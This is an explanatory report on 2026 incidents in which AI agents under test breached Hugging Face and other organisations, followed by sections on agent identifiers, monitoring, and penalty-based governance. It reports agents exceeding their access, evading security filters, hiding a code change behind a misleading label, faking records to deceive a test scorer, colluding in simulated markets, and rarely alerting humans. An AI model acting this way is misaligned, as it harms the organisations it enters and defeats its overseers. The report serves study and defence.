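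The first account of the damage was incomplete. On 16 July, Hugging Face reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and said it was still assessing the damage. In August, OpenAI reported that the agents had also run code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied private data, some of it encrypted, into public storage. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets that its users download. Such tampering could have spread the harm much further.

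### What ended the attack

Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, but METR's evidence makes it unclear how much this outside defence did to stop the attack. A large share of the agents had already stopped running at the same moment, at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, and all eleven agents that METR's analysis ranked as the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that day. METR does not know why, but it suspects that some external process shut them down, because the agents had not been discussing an approaching end to their budgets.

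The attack had therefore lost most of its strength, possibly by luck, more than a day before Hugging Face acted. The lockout still mattered, because the remaining agents had collected further credentials on 12 July and copied private source code early on the 13th. When their access stopped working, some assumed the service was overloaded and waited for it to recover, while one told the others that its route no longer worked.

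Hugging Face's routine defences had less effect. The site rejected some of the agents as bots, and a scanner refused files that contained a secret credential. The agents treated each barrier as a technical problem and looked for a way around it. Some agents also lost time waiting for the owners of private datasets to answer their requests for access.

The events at OpenAI on 19 July better illustrate how much response time matters. The monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. Much of the damage in OpenAI's timeline for that day happened in those five and a half hours, when agents read 956 stored secrets, took full control of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account.

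Some of these agents ran on a different model from the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. They regained administrator access with material that the earlier agents had left in shared storage. Even a complete shutdown on 13 July would not have removed that material, so responders have to stop an agent and also search for what it left behind.

No agent alerted a human to the hacking or cheating. METR searched its roughly 1,300 transcripts for cases in which an agent considered doing so and found between three and six. Some of those agents decided that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to reach anyone.

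### Safety filters blocked the victim's investigation

To work out what the agents had done, Hugging Face had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It first sent the material to leading AI models through their providers' commercial services, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The filters could not distinguish a company investigating an attack from someone preparing one.

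Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anybody can download and run on their own machines, so no provider could refuse the work. With the model's help, Hugging Face reconstructed the timeline, identified the affected credentials and separated real damage from decoy activity in hours, when this would usually have taken days. Running the model itself also let the company keep the attack data, and the credentials in it, on its own systems.

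METR had the same problem when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. OpenAI solved it by giving the investigators a version without the cyber filters, which METR describes as crucial to its work. METR could get this version because it was working at OpenAI's invitation. Hugging Face was dealing with an emergency and did not yet know which developer's model had attacked it.

The filters restricted only the defender, because OpenAI had deliberately turned them off for the agents in the test. That is unusual, and it doesn't follow that providers should remove the filters, since they also obstruct ordinary criminals. Hugging Face itself says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It recommends that defenders choose a capable model, check it and have it ready on their own infrastructure before an incident.

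This is sensible advice for a company whose business is running AI models. The timber merchant has neither the hardware nor the staff to follow it, and would need a security firm with such a model or a provider that had approved the merchant in advance. Open-weight models are also just as available to attackers, and Hugging Face's experience does not show how far this offsets the benefit to defenders.

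### The other incidents

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during tests with faulty settings. Some of the tests took place in April, so the public learned of them three to four months later. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), a malicious software package that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems.

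The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%) of its own cyber testing. The outside defence in this case was a human maintainer, who looks after a software project and decides which changes to accept. The maintainer rejected the agent's malicious code.

Such reviews are an old precaution that takes little effort, and they work whether a person or an agent wrote the code. But they depend on the reviewer looking past the description. One of the agents at Hugging Face proposed a change to a private code repository and gave it a bland, misleading label. The change was never released, but an automatic process had already run some of the agent's code by the time the proposal closed, and a review can't protect systems that run code without waiting for its result.

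The longest delay involved a portal of Medicare, the US health insurance programme that mainly serves older people. The government was notified of an agent's activity there 84 days later. Someone else may have detected the activity sooner, but an affected party cannot protect records or warn the people in them until it learns of the activity.

| Incident | Who noticed | Lag | What ended it | Damage |
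|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of a shared service at OpenAI, 26 June | OpenAI's monitoring tool | About 1 day to a first alert, 9 to discovery of the takeover | OpenAI took the service offline after it crashed | Service outage, loss of administrator control |
| Breach of Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face | About 2 days | Many agents stopped for unknown reasons, then Hugging Face cut off the rest | Code run on 41 servers; credentials, private data and 4 code repositories taken |
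| The same breach, as OpenAI learned of it | OpenAI, with evidence from Hugging Face | 8 days to an alert, 9 to the connection | Already over by 13 July, before OpenAI's alert | As above |
| Intrusion into OpenAI's infrastructure, 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool | Same day, then 5.5 hours before action | OpenAI stopped the tests | 956 secrets read, machines compromised |
| Anthropic's tests, from April | – | 3 to 4 months from the earliest tests to public disclosure | – | 3 organisations breached, malicious package run on 15 systems |
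| UK AI Security Institute's tests | A human maintainer, in the case of the malicious code | Caught at review | The maintainer rejected the code | None from the rejected code |
| Medicare portal | – | 84 days until the government heard | – | – |

The lags in the table do not all measure the same thing, so an average would be meaningless. They show two kinds of delay, either of which can ruin a response. Information may take weeks to reach the party that needs it, as in the Medicare case, or it may arrive quickly but lead to no action, as at OpenAI in June. Better detection alone would fix neither problem. Fixing the first requires a duty or habit of telling victims, and fixing the second requires someone with the authority to stop a test before its purpose is fully understood.

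### Epoch AI's decoy and message line

In October 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, responded to intruding agents by setting up a decoy endpoint (a false address that looks like part of a real system). It also gave agents a way to message its staff.

A decoy is useful because no legitimate user has any reason to visit it, so almost any request to it deserves attention. An ordinary monitor has to pick out a few suspicious requests among thousands of normal ones. Decoys could therefore shorten the detection lag considerably for an organisation that cannot afford an AI system to sort its signals. OpenAI is also adding what it calls "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems. Decoys are weaker against agents that communicate, because one agent that recognises a decoy can warn the others. They also detect only agents that explore, and would miss one that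 went straight to the merchant's customer records.

METR found in July that some of the few agents that thought of reporting the attack saw no way to reach a human. A message line would give agents a way to do so. It costs little, and even one early message might have saved Hugging Face a weekend. An agent that has reached a system by mistake could also use the line to ask whether it is allowed to be there.

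But the same evidence suggests that few agents would use a line to staff. At most six of METR's roughly 1,300 transcripts contained any thought of alerting a human. Some agents took their concerns to the message board instead and treated the other agents as the authority. The line would therefore do more good if developers also trained their models to use it, which means this measure outside the model depends partly on alignment. Staff would also have to treat the messages with caution, since an agent can send a false one.

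### What the known cases leave out

Most of these incidents happened during tests, often with safeguards reduced and with far more computing power than a customer's agent would get. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once, and some ran for days. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that surround its commercial products reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. If that result holds up, the rate of misconduct in the tests is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use.

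It is harder to say whether the tests make detection lags look longer or shorter than they would otherwise be. A crowd of agents that crashes a service is easier to notice than one purchasing agent that opens one wrong file. OpenAI also had extensive records of its agents' reasoning, which few operators or victims would have. Both differences suggest that a quiet intrusion at an ordinary firm would take longer to find.

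The sample also contains only cases that somebody discovered, so it leaves out any intrusion from 2026 that will take two years to find or will never be found. The known detection lags are therefore likely to be shorter on average than the lags for all intrusions, but we can't tell from the data by how much.

The agents also made little effort to hide from people. METR found that they often reasoned about how to avoid automatic security checks, but very rarely about how to avoid human attention. About 7% of the transcripts did contain fake entries for an agent's actions, but the ones METR found were small experiments meant to deceive the test's scorer. An agent that put the same effort into deceiving a security team might have been much harder to catch. The two-day lag at Hugging Face is evidence about agents in a hurry to pass a test, so it would be unwise to plan for patient agents on the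 same basis.

METR had too much material to read in the time available, so it relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to search and summarise the transcripts. METR noticed that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. METR found no sign that the model had lied, but says it might not have noticed if it had.

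## Identifying agents and monitoring what they do

Hugging Face locked the intruding agents out on 13 July but did not learn whose they were until 20 July. A label traceable to OpenAI could have let Hugging Face find out with a phone call, but nothing would have made the agents show one during the intrusion.

Much of the thinking about labels that identify AI agents comes from three papers led by Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers, real-time monitoring and logs of what agents do. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out what an identifier would contain and how others could check it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds ways to tie an agent to a legal person and to certify claims about it. It compares such shared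 systems to traffic lights and speed cameras, which make roads safer without retraining drivers.

### How an outsider could trace an agent

Suppose the furniture maker's purchasing agent runs on the computers of an AI company, its host. When the agent starts work, the host gives it an identifier, a unique string of characters. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues attach the identifier to an instance, which is roughly one run of a system for one user. A label for the model would not show which of the many agents running on it opened the timber merchant's records. The identifier can link to other information, such as test results, past incidents and the identifiers of any sub-agents the agent has started. Without the sub-agents' identifiers, a merchant that dealt only with a sub-agent could not find the agent that started it.

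The host then checks the furniture maker's identity and links it to the agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* calls this identity binding and compares it to a car's number plate, which anyone can read but not everyone can trace to the owner. The merchant might learn only that the agent acts for a real firm, while the host or a trusted intermediary withholds the firm's name until someone has a good reason to ask for it. The resulting credential can also include limits the furniture maker has set, such as a maximum order of £10,000.

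Since anyone can copy a string of characters, the merchant has to check that the credential is genuine. Digital signatures solve most of this problem. The agent's software signs each request with a secret key, and the host publishes a matching public key. The merchant's site uses the public key to confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the request and that nobody altered it on the way. The site can then detect an attacker who invents an identifier and attributes it to a respectable host, but not one who has stolen the secret key. Even a perfect check establishes only who sent the request, so the merchant still has to decide whether to trust the host.

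The merchant's site logs each request with the agent's identifier, showing which files the agent opened. The host keeps its own log, which may show what the agent was trying to do. Both logs contain the same identifier, so an investigator can match their entries. The logs need to be on systems the agent cannot write to, or it could remove the evidence. Each entry also commonly includes a short mathematical summary of the previous one, so that changing any entry later creates a detectable mismatch. This does not prevent tampering, so a separate copy is still worth having.

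If the merchant reports an intrusion, the host can stop the agent and revoke its credential. A merchant acting alone can only block the agent from its own site, and the agent may continue on other sites. A shared identifier also lets the host connect complaints from different merchants. But revocation works only if sites keep checking whether a credential is still valid. It is simpler to have credentials expire after a few minutes, so that the host only has to stop renewing them. The host must also revoke the credentials of any sub-agents, which it can do only if it recorded their links to the agent at the start.

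### Standards, products and actual use

Of the steps, the signature check is the closest to becoming a common standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical rules, has an active working group, *Web Bot Auth*, on how bots can prove their identity to websites. In its draft protocol, each request points to the operator's public keys, which the operator publishes at a standard address, so a site can check an agent's signature even if it has never dealt with the operator. A related IETF draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would give operators a common format for describing their agents. The main protocol was still a draft in September, when it was cited by *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for obtaining consent and payment from agents that use websites.

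Products already use the method. *The age of agents*, from Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, describes the company's category of "signed agents", which act for individual users. The platform that runs such an agent signs the agent's requests, and Cloudflare checks the signatures. The timber merchant would learn the platform's name but not necessarily the furniture maker's, so the merchant would still depend on the platform to find the responsible firm.

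In a February 2026 concept paper, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed that organisations treat their AI agents as identifiable entities instead of anonymous automation with shared credentials, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. NIST wants to build on existing standards. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards* lists several, including OAuth, which lets people give software limited access to an account without sharing their password.

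*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published in October after more than 600 responses, sets out ten NIST principles. Under these, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal and revocable access and a record of its actions that it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Doug Cossa, a senior intelligence official, said in August that the US government had no unified system across agencies for establishing an agent's identity, PYMNTS reported in *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

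*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how many agents identify themselves. It covers 30 widely used agents, using public information up to the end of 2025. Only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically. Seven published stable names and internet addresses that a site could use to recognise them, while six used settings that made their traffic look like a person's. Twenty-one had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI.

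Monitoring by operators was also patchy. Ten agents gave their users detailed records of their actions and reasoning, but twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a limit. Staufer and colleagues relied on documents and did not test the agents. Companies commented substantively on only four of the 30 entries, so some may have had safeguards that they did not publish. The figures are also nearly a year old. Even so, they suggest that a timber merchant who demanded signatures in late 2026 would probably turn away most agents.

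Websites are no better prepared. Cloudflare scanned the 200,000 most visited domains, excluding some types of site, and concluded in *Introducing the Agent Readiness score* that the web was "not very" ready for agents. Of those sites, 78% had a file listing pages bots should avoid, but only 4% used it to state preferences about AI, according to webhosting.today's *Cloudflare built a tool that scores sites on AI readiness* (2026). Fewer than 15 sites published the descriptions that help agents find and use a site's services. These figures don't show how many sites check signatures, which would be more useful to know.

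Companies seem overconfident about their own monitoring. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* reports a survey of IT leaders by WanAware, which sells monitoring software. Nine in ten were confident they could find rogue agents, but only 26% expected to know within minutes how much effect those agents had had. WanAware has an interest in finding such a gap, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also describes the infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour as relatively immature.

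### Why most alarms would be false

An identifier helps a service trace an agent it already suspects, but the service first has to know which agents to suspect. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues propose software that examines agents' activity as it happens and flags or blocks anything suspicious. This suits clear rules, such as spending limits, because the software has to decide immediately. Less clear cases are harder, mainly because harmful sessions are rare.

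Suppose an online marketplace handles 10 million agent sessions, of which 100 are harmful. Its detector catches 99% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. That produces 99 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so only about 1% of the alarms are real.

The general formula is:

share of alarms that are real = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, the proportion of sessions that are harmful, s is the proportion of harmful sessions the detector catches, and f is the proportion of harmless sessions it wrongly flags. Raising s from 99% to 100% would add one true alarm. For half of the alarms to be real, f would have to fall to about one in 100,000, a hundredth of the rate for the marketplace's already good detector.

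At ten minutes per alarm, the marketplace's staff would need almost 1,700 hours to check them all. They would start to skim, and someone who has just dismissed 99 false alarms may well dismiss a real one.

A second check can reduce this workload. Suppose it covers only flagged sessions and keeps 90% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. The remaining alarms would take about 32 hours to read, and nearly half would be real. But the second check would also discard ten harmful sessions that the first had caught. It works this well only if the two checks make different mistakes. If they run on the same model, both may flag the same harmless oddities, and the second check might keep half of the false alarms instead of 1%.

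The marketplace could also monitor fewer sessions. Suppose 80 of the 100 harmful sessions are among the 100,000 that touch customer records. Running the original detector on only those sessions raises the base rate eightyfold and works almost as well as adding a second check, although it misses the other 20 harmful sessions.

| Arrangement | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Harmful sessions missed |
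|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector, all sessions | 99 | 10,000 | 1% | 1 |
| With an independent second check | 89 | 100 | 47% | 11 |
| With a second check that keeps half of the false alarms | 89 | 5,000 | 2% | 11 |
| One detector, only sessions that touch customer records | 79 | 100 | 44% | 21 |

These numbers are invented, and a real marketplace would struggle to fill in the last column because it does not know what it has missed. The example also treats each session separately, but harmful sessions may come in groups, as they did in July when about 700 agents attacked one company. Software that compares sessions might detect such a group even if no single session looks suspicious. Identifiers make this comparison easier by showing which sessions belong to the same agent or operator.

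Connor Tabarrok of Equistamp, a startup that evaluates AI safety, told IT Brew that the way a monitor interprets logs can itself become a weakness. A second check that uses different information, such as whether the agent's credential authorized what it did, would be harder to mislead in the same way.

### An agent that carries no identifier

The timber merchant could turn away every agent that lacks an identifier only if it could tell agents from people. More than half of internet traffic is now non-human, according to Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on*. This traffic includes search engine crawlers, so a merchant that blocked all of it would disappear from search results. The puzzles that websites use to check that a visitor is human have become unreliable, and they annoy customers.

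Some companies do not think their agents should have to identify themselves. Perplexity, an AI search company, argues that an assistant fetching a page for a user works just like a human assistant. Staufer and colleagues recount that Amazon threatened the company with legal action because Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity's argument has some merit when the agent is only reading a public price list, but much less when it can place orders or open accounts faster than any human assistant could.

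A merchant can give operators a reason to identify their agents. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues suggest a separate channel for agents, with simpler pages and higher limits than the site for humans. The merchant could close this channel in an emergency without shutting out human customers. Agents could still use the human site, so the merchant would still need limits there.

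Researchers are also trying to recognise agents that do not identify themselves. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) and *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) develop fingerprints, which combine several kinds of technical trace that an agent leaves when it visits a website. The first study collected fingerprints by sending AI tools to decoy sites. A fingerprint is more likely to reveal which product visited than which customer sent it, and an operator could change its agent's fingerprint by updating the software.

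*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to find the customer behind an agent. An investigator places distinctive wording, or a "canary", in material that the agent will read, and the agent's host then searches its records for the session that contains it. Nobody has to register agents in advance. In tests on real agents, simple canaries worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to evade them, and canaries that relied on meaning still worked when someone tried to remove them. The method requires the investigator to know which hosts to ask, and the hosts to have kept their records and be willing to search them.

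### A valid credential and an agent that exceeds its authority

The plywood agent could have passed every identity check, because it worked for a real customer and was placing a real order. If the merchant's site treated a valid credential as general permission, the agent could then have accessed the customer records without any further check.

*Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), the August post that opened NIST's series on agent identity, discussed some of the common practices that make this more likely. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊*, a Japanese account of the post, lists agents that use a person's own login details, long-lived keys, and agents that inherit all of a user's permissions. Shared login details are especially bad for tracing, because the log shows the person's name whether the person or the agent acted. Asking someone to approve every action is not a reliable remedy, because people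 who get too many requests start approving them by reflex. Fisher's post points instead to a "flight plan" of permitted actions that people approve in advance, along with a way to stop an agent that departs from it.

Such a plan would have confined the plywood agent to the ordering pages. The merchant's site would not have needed to assess whether the request for customer records looked suspicious, which would have avoided the base-rate problem. JetStream, a company that IT Brew interviewed, applies a similar idea inside firms. Its software checks agents against a plan of their approved roles, so it could isolate a flight-booking agent that tried to order computers and leave the other agents running.

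Fixed rules are less useful when an agent misuses a permission it was given. An agent with authority to spend £10,000 could spend all of it on the wrong plywood without breaking a rule. Agents can also use stolen credentials. The agents that entered Hugging Face, for example, used exposed login details. A credential that works only with a separate secret key is harder to steal, as long as the agent cannot also reach the key. If these precautions fail, the merchant at least has a log and a responsible firm to contact, which is more than it would have with an anonymous agent.

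### An agent on hardware that nobody supervises

Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model and run an agent without a host. There may then be no independent log of the agent's work and nobody with the authority to switch it off. An investigator could not trace the agent with a canary either, because no host would have records to search. If the agent has a credential, revoking that credential only keeps the agent out of services that check it.

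Chan and colleagues suggest in *Visibility into AI Agents* that cloud companies could look for customers running very large numbers of agents and ask them for evidence of safeguards. This might have some effect on a large operation, but it would miss a single agent running on someone's office computer.

Services have more influence, because an agent can't move money or buy plywood unless a bank or merchant cooperates. Services could require identifiers even from agents without a host. People who run their own agents for ordinary purposes would then need an easy way to get an identifier. Chan and colleagues mention as a model Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives websites free security certificates.

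The easier an identifier is to get, the less a merchant can infer from it. A free identifier, available to anyone, lets the merchant recognize a returning visitor and block it, but the visitor's owner can come back with a new identifier a minute later. Requiring proof of legal identity makes this much harder, but it excludes people who cannot or do not want to provide it. Banks already require such proof, so they could extend it to agents fairly easily. The merchant might ask for it only when an agent wants to buy on credit.

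Neither approach reveals an agent that avoids services that check. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with AI capabilities, and that people cannot contain what they cannot see. This argument applies most strongly to agents on unsupervised hardware, where better identifiers will not help much.

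### Privacy and the power of issuers

A log detailed enough to reconstruct what an agent did is also a record of the person it worked for. If an agent books someone's medical appointments, pays their bills and answers their letters, its host may hold a fuller record of them than any doctor or bank would. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 30 experts, describes this as a paradox. For example, auditors must be able to examine a medical agent that could make a catastrophic error, but the records they need may contain intimate details about patients.

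Jenkins and colleagues suggest keeping records in layers, each open to different people, with separate retention rules for routine activity and for evidence that regulators need. A court might then see the furniture maker's instructions to its agent, while the merchant would see only what the agent did on the merchant's site. Jenkins and colleagues do not think engineering alone can settle who may see which layer.

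Even an identifier with no name attached lets sites recognise an agent from one visit to the next, much as cookies do with browsers. Chan and colleagues warn in *IDs for AI Systems* that advertisers or governments could use this to influence particular agents and their users. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that would let a site separate wanted from unwanted bots, and limit how often they visit, without tying a request to a particular sender. That would be enough for an agent that reads a price list, but a merchant that needs to know whose agent has opened its customer records should be able to require a traceable identifier. Chan and colleagues likewise favour limited experiments with identifiers, mainly where agents make financial transactions or contact people, and think services should otherwise stay open to agents without them.

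Whoever issues identifiers can also refuse or revoke them. If most banks and shops required one, an issuer could shut a small firm out of much of the economy, whether by mistake or to favour its own customers. The issuer might also be the firm's main competitor. In its own scheme, Cloudflare already both checks the signatures and writes the policy that signed agents must follow. This is convenient for websites, but it would give one company a lot of power if such signatures became necessary for ordinary business.

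An issuer's approval may not be good evidence that an agent is trustworthy either. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues give the example of TrustARC, formerly TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often did not carry out the checks it claimed to make. A 2009 study found that the sites it had certified were significantly less trustworthy than others, apparently because less trustworthy sites were more likely to seek certification. A merchant that took fewer precautions with certified agents could likewise end up trusting the less trustworthy ones. Having several issuers would reduce the power of each, but they might compete for customers by making less thorough checks, so they would need outside auditors. Firms would also need a way to appeal when an issuer revoked their credentials, before they lost too many orders.

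## Rules and sanctions among interacting agents

The timber merchant can use an identifier to find out whose agent entered its records, but the identifier doesn't give the agent a reason to stay out next time. Rules with penalties might provide one. A central authority could enforce them, or agents could enforce them on one another by refusing to deal with offenders. Researchers have tried both kinds of enforcement, so far mainly in simple simulated economies.

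### Supervised markets for agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, sets out a detailed plan for central enforcement. The plan addresses the possibility that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, will first appear in a group of agents. For example, one agent might find a company's filings, a second extract the figures and a third analyse them, together producing a financial report that none could produce alone. Tests of individual models would miss an ability like this.

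They propose that agents deal with one another in a supervised market, separated from the open internet, the banking system and critical infrastructure. Information and money could enter or leave only through monitored channels. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper on the same idea, suggests that higher-risk sectors may need to test agents in a completely closed market first.

Every agent in the market would have an identifier linked to its legal owner and would deposit a bond before taking on high-stakes work. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the bond would go to the injured party or an insurance pool. Circuit breakers would slow or halt trading after warning signs such as a sudden jump in transactions. Agents would also pay for costs they impose on others. For instance, an agent that filled a shared database with near-duplicates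 would pay a higher fee because the duplicates would make the database slower and less accurate for other users.

This market is the first of four layers of defence, followed by safety requirements for each agent, monitoring with human oversight, and regulation. The second layer still requires every agent to be aligned, so the plan supplements alignment.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties. The market is useful only if agents can affect the world outside it, but each channel that lets them do so is also a way for harm to get out. Safety checks take time and money, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. Whoever controls the market's central systems could also abuse them. A group of agents that gained control could disable the safeguards or turn them against others.

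Some of the tools are also immature. Tomašev and colleagues suggest smart contracts, programs that release a payment automatically once certain conditions hold. For complicated work, an AI judge would decide whether the conditions had been met. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that AI and blockchain technology are still in the very early stages of meaningful integration. They also point out that a blockchain system can check that data came from a particular source, but not that the data are correct. If the furniture maker's agent misbehaved but persuaded the judge otherwise, the contract would still pay out.

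### Governance graphs

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) respond to the DeepMind proposal with a more precise way of writing down rules. Their "governance graph" is a public diagram of the states an agent can be in and the events that move it from one state to another. In the simplest version, an agent is either active or suspended. A four-state version adds a warning and a fine between the two, and lets agents return to active status through good behaviour. More states let the penalty fit the offence better but make the graph harder to set up and check.

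One program, called the Oracle, compares agents' observable actions with the rules. A second program, the Controller, applies the penalties and can make only the moves in the graph. Neither program needs information about how an agent works inside. If the timber merchant joined a market with such a graph, the furniture maker's agent might get a warning for trying to open the customer records once, and a suspension for trying again.

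Pierucci and colleagues draw a distinction between a norm, which tells an agent what it must do, and a rule, which adds an "or else". They argue that training and written instructions give an agent only norms, which it may override under pressure. A penalty changes what the agent gains by breaking them. If detection is certain, the penalty only has to exceed the gain. If it is uncertain, the condition is

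p × S ≥ G

where p is the chance of detection and penalty, S is the size of the penalty and G is the gain from breaking the rule. If the plywood agent saves £500 by using another customer's terms and the merchant catches one such intrusion in four, the penalty has to be at least £2,000. A bond ensures that the money is there to take, but a bond of £2,000 for each agent might keep small firms out of the market.

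Pierucci and colleagues go too far in claiming that this works regardless of an agent's goals, because a fine deters an agent only if it reduces something the agent is trying to increase. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a passing score on a test, and a fine for OpenAI would have given them little reason to stop. OpenAI would have cared about the fine, so fines may work better on operators than on agents. Unlike a fine, suspension stops an agent whatever its goals, provided the agent has no other way to continue.

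The two proposals also differ on secrecy. Pierucci and colleagues want to publish the whole graph so that agents can foresee the consequences of their actions and auditors can check the rules. Tomašev and colleagues want to hide how the monitoring works, because a capable agent that knew the threshold for an alarm would stay just below it. The two aims are partly compatible, because a market for agents could publish its penalties without revealing how it monitors, much as tax authorities publish the penalties for evasion but not which returns they will audit.

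### A test in a simulated market

In *Institutional AI*, a companion paper with the same main title, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested a governance graph on AI agents that ran competing firms. They used a Cournot market with two firms and two goods. In this standard economic model, firms choose how much to produce, and prices fall as total output rises.

Lin and colleagues had earlier found that AI agents in such a market soon divided it up, with each firm concentrating on the good it could make more cheaply. Dividing the market reduces competition, and the agents did it without being told to collude or being able to message each other. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore measured collusion by its results. They compared how much the firms specialised, and how much one firm dominated each good, with what economic theory predicts when each firm independently maximises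 its profit. They then graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion).

They compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each. In the first, the agents had no rules. In the second, their instructions banned collusion, but nobody enforced the ban. In the third, a governance graph imposed warnings, fines and suspensions. Fines started at 35% of a firm's profit for the round and rose to 100%, with a minimum of $200. The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in six combinations.

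| Result | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The graph reduced the average collusion grade in all six combinations, while the written ban made no reliable difference. When both firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, the average grade was higher with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93). This is evidence against relying on a sentence in an agent's instructions to prevent collusion. It is weaker evidence about training, which the experiment did not test.

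The penalties did not deter the agents completely. The Controller issued 427 fines, almost five per run, and acted against at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs. It suspended firms only 12 times and refused 244 requests for suspension because the evidence had not persisted for long enough. The agents broke the rules, were penalised and then colluded less. That is still useful when the harm is a high price, but it would be less useful when the first offence is the disclosure of private records.

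The experiment was also unusually favourable to the enforcers. The Oracle could see every firm's output, and no firm could leave the market and return under another name. The researchers graded collusion by specialisation and market concentration, which were also two of the Oracle's four warning signals. The agents may partly have learned to avoid what the Oracle measured, and firms that were allowed to communicate might have found a form of collusion that it did not measure. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could game fixed thresholds, and want to test the graph with more firms and with communication between them.

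### Agents that discipline one another

Central enforcement depends on someone who can see what agents do and has authority over them. In *Interactive Alignment*, the Princeton economist Chassang (2026) asks whether agents could instead keep one another aligned. Chassang imagines a distant future in which AI agents do all the productive work, and humans choose the agents' first principles but have no control after that.

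He studies this with a farming game. Each farm grows either barley or hops and has to trade with a farm of the other kind to make beer. It then gives some of the beer to humans and invests the rest in expansion. In each round some farms die, and the farms that invest more are more likely to win the vacant places. The new farm in each place inherits the winner's principles. Giving beer to humans therefore slows a farm's growth, and alignment has to survive despite this disadvantage.

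Simple altruism cannot survive competition. Suppose every farm gives half its beer to humans and trades with anyone. A farm that stops giving can invest twice as much as its neighbours without losing any trade, so its principles spread until humans get nothing.

Farms could exclude selfish farms by trading only with farms that share. A lone selfish farm would then find no partner and make no beer. Chassang calls farms with this rule altruistic enforcers. But a farm that kept sharing and stopped checking its partners would lose nothing, because its partners all share anyway and none of them requires it to check. Farms like this can become common without anyone noticing a problem, and selfish farms can then find partners.

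A second rule could require farms to trade only with farms that check their partners. That would protect the first rule, but a farm could drop the second without penalty. A third rule would protect the second but have the same weakness. However long the list, nothing protects the last rule. Farms can drop it, which leaves the rule before it unprotected, and so on back to the first. Chassang proves that no finite list of this kind is stable.

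A rule that refers to itself avoids the problem. A norm enforcer shares with humans and refuses to trade with any farm that has weakened any of its principles, including this rule. A farm that departs from the norm in any way therefore loses its trade with enforcers. If only a few farms depart, they can trade only with one another, and since they rarely meet, they make very little beer and die out.

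### How many invaders it takes

Norm enforcement has a limit even in this simple model. Suppose that norm enforcers give a share s of their beer to humans and that selfish invaders make up a share e of all farms. The two groups do not trade with each other. An enforcer finds a partner with probability 1 − e and invests 1 − s of the beer, so its average investment is (1 − s)(1 − e). An invader finds a partner with probability e and invests everything, which gives an average of e. The invaders grow faster once e exceeds

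(1 − s) / (2 − s)

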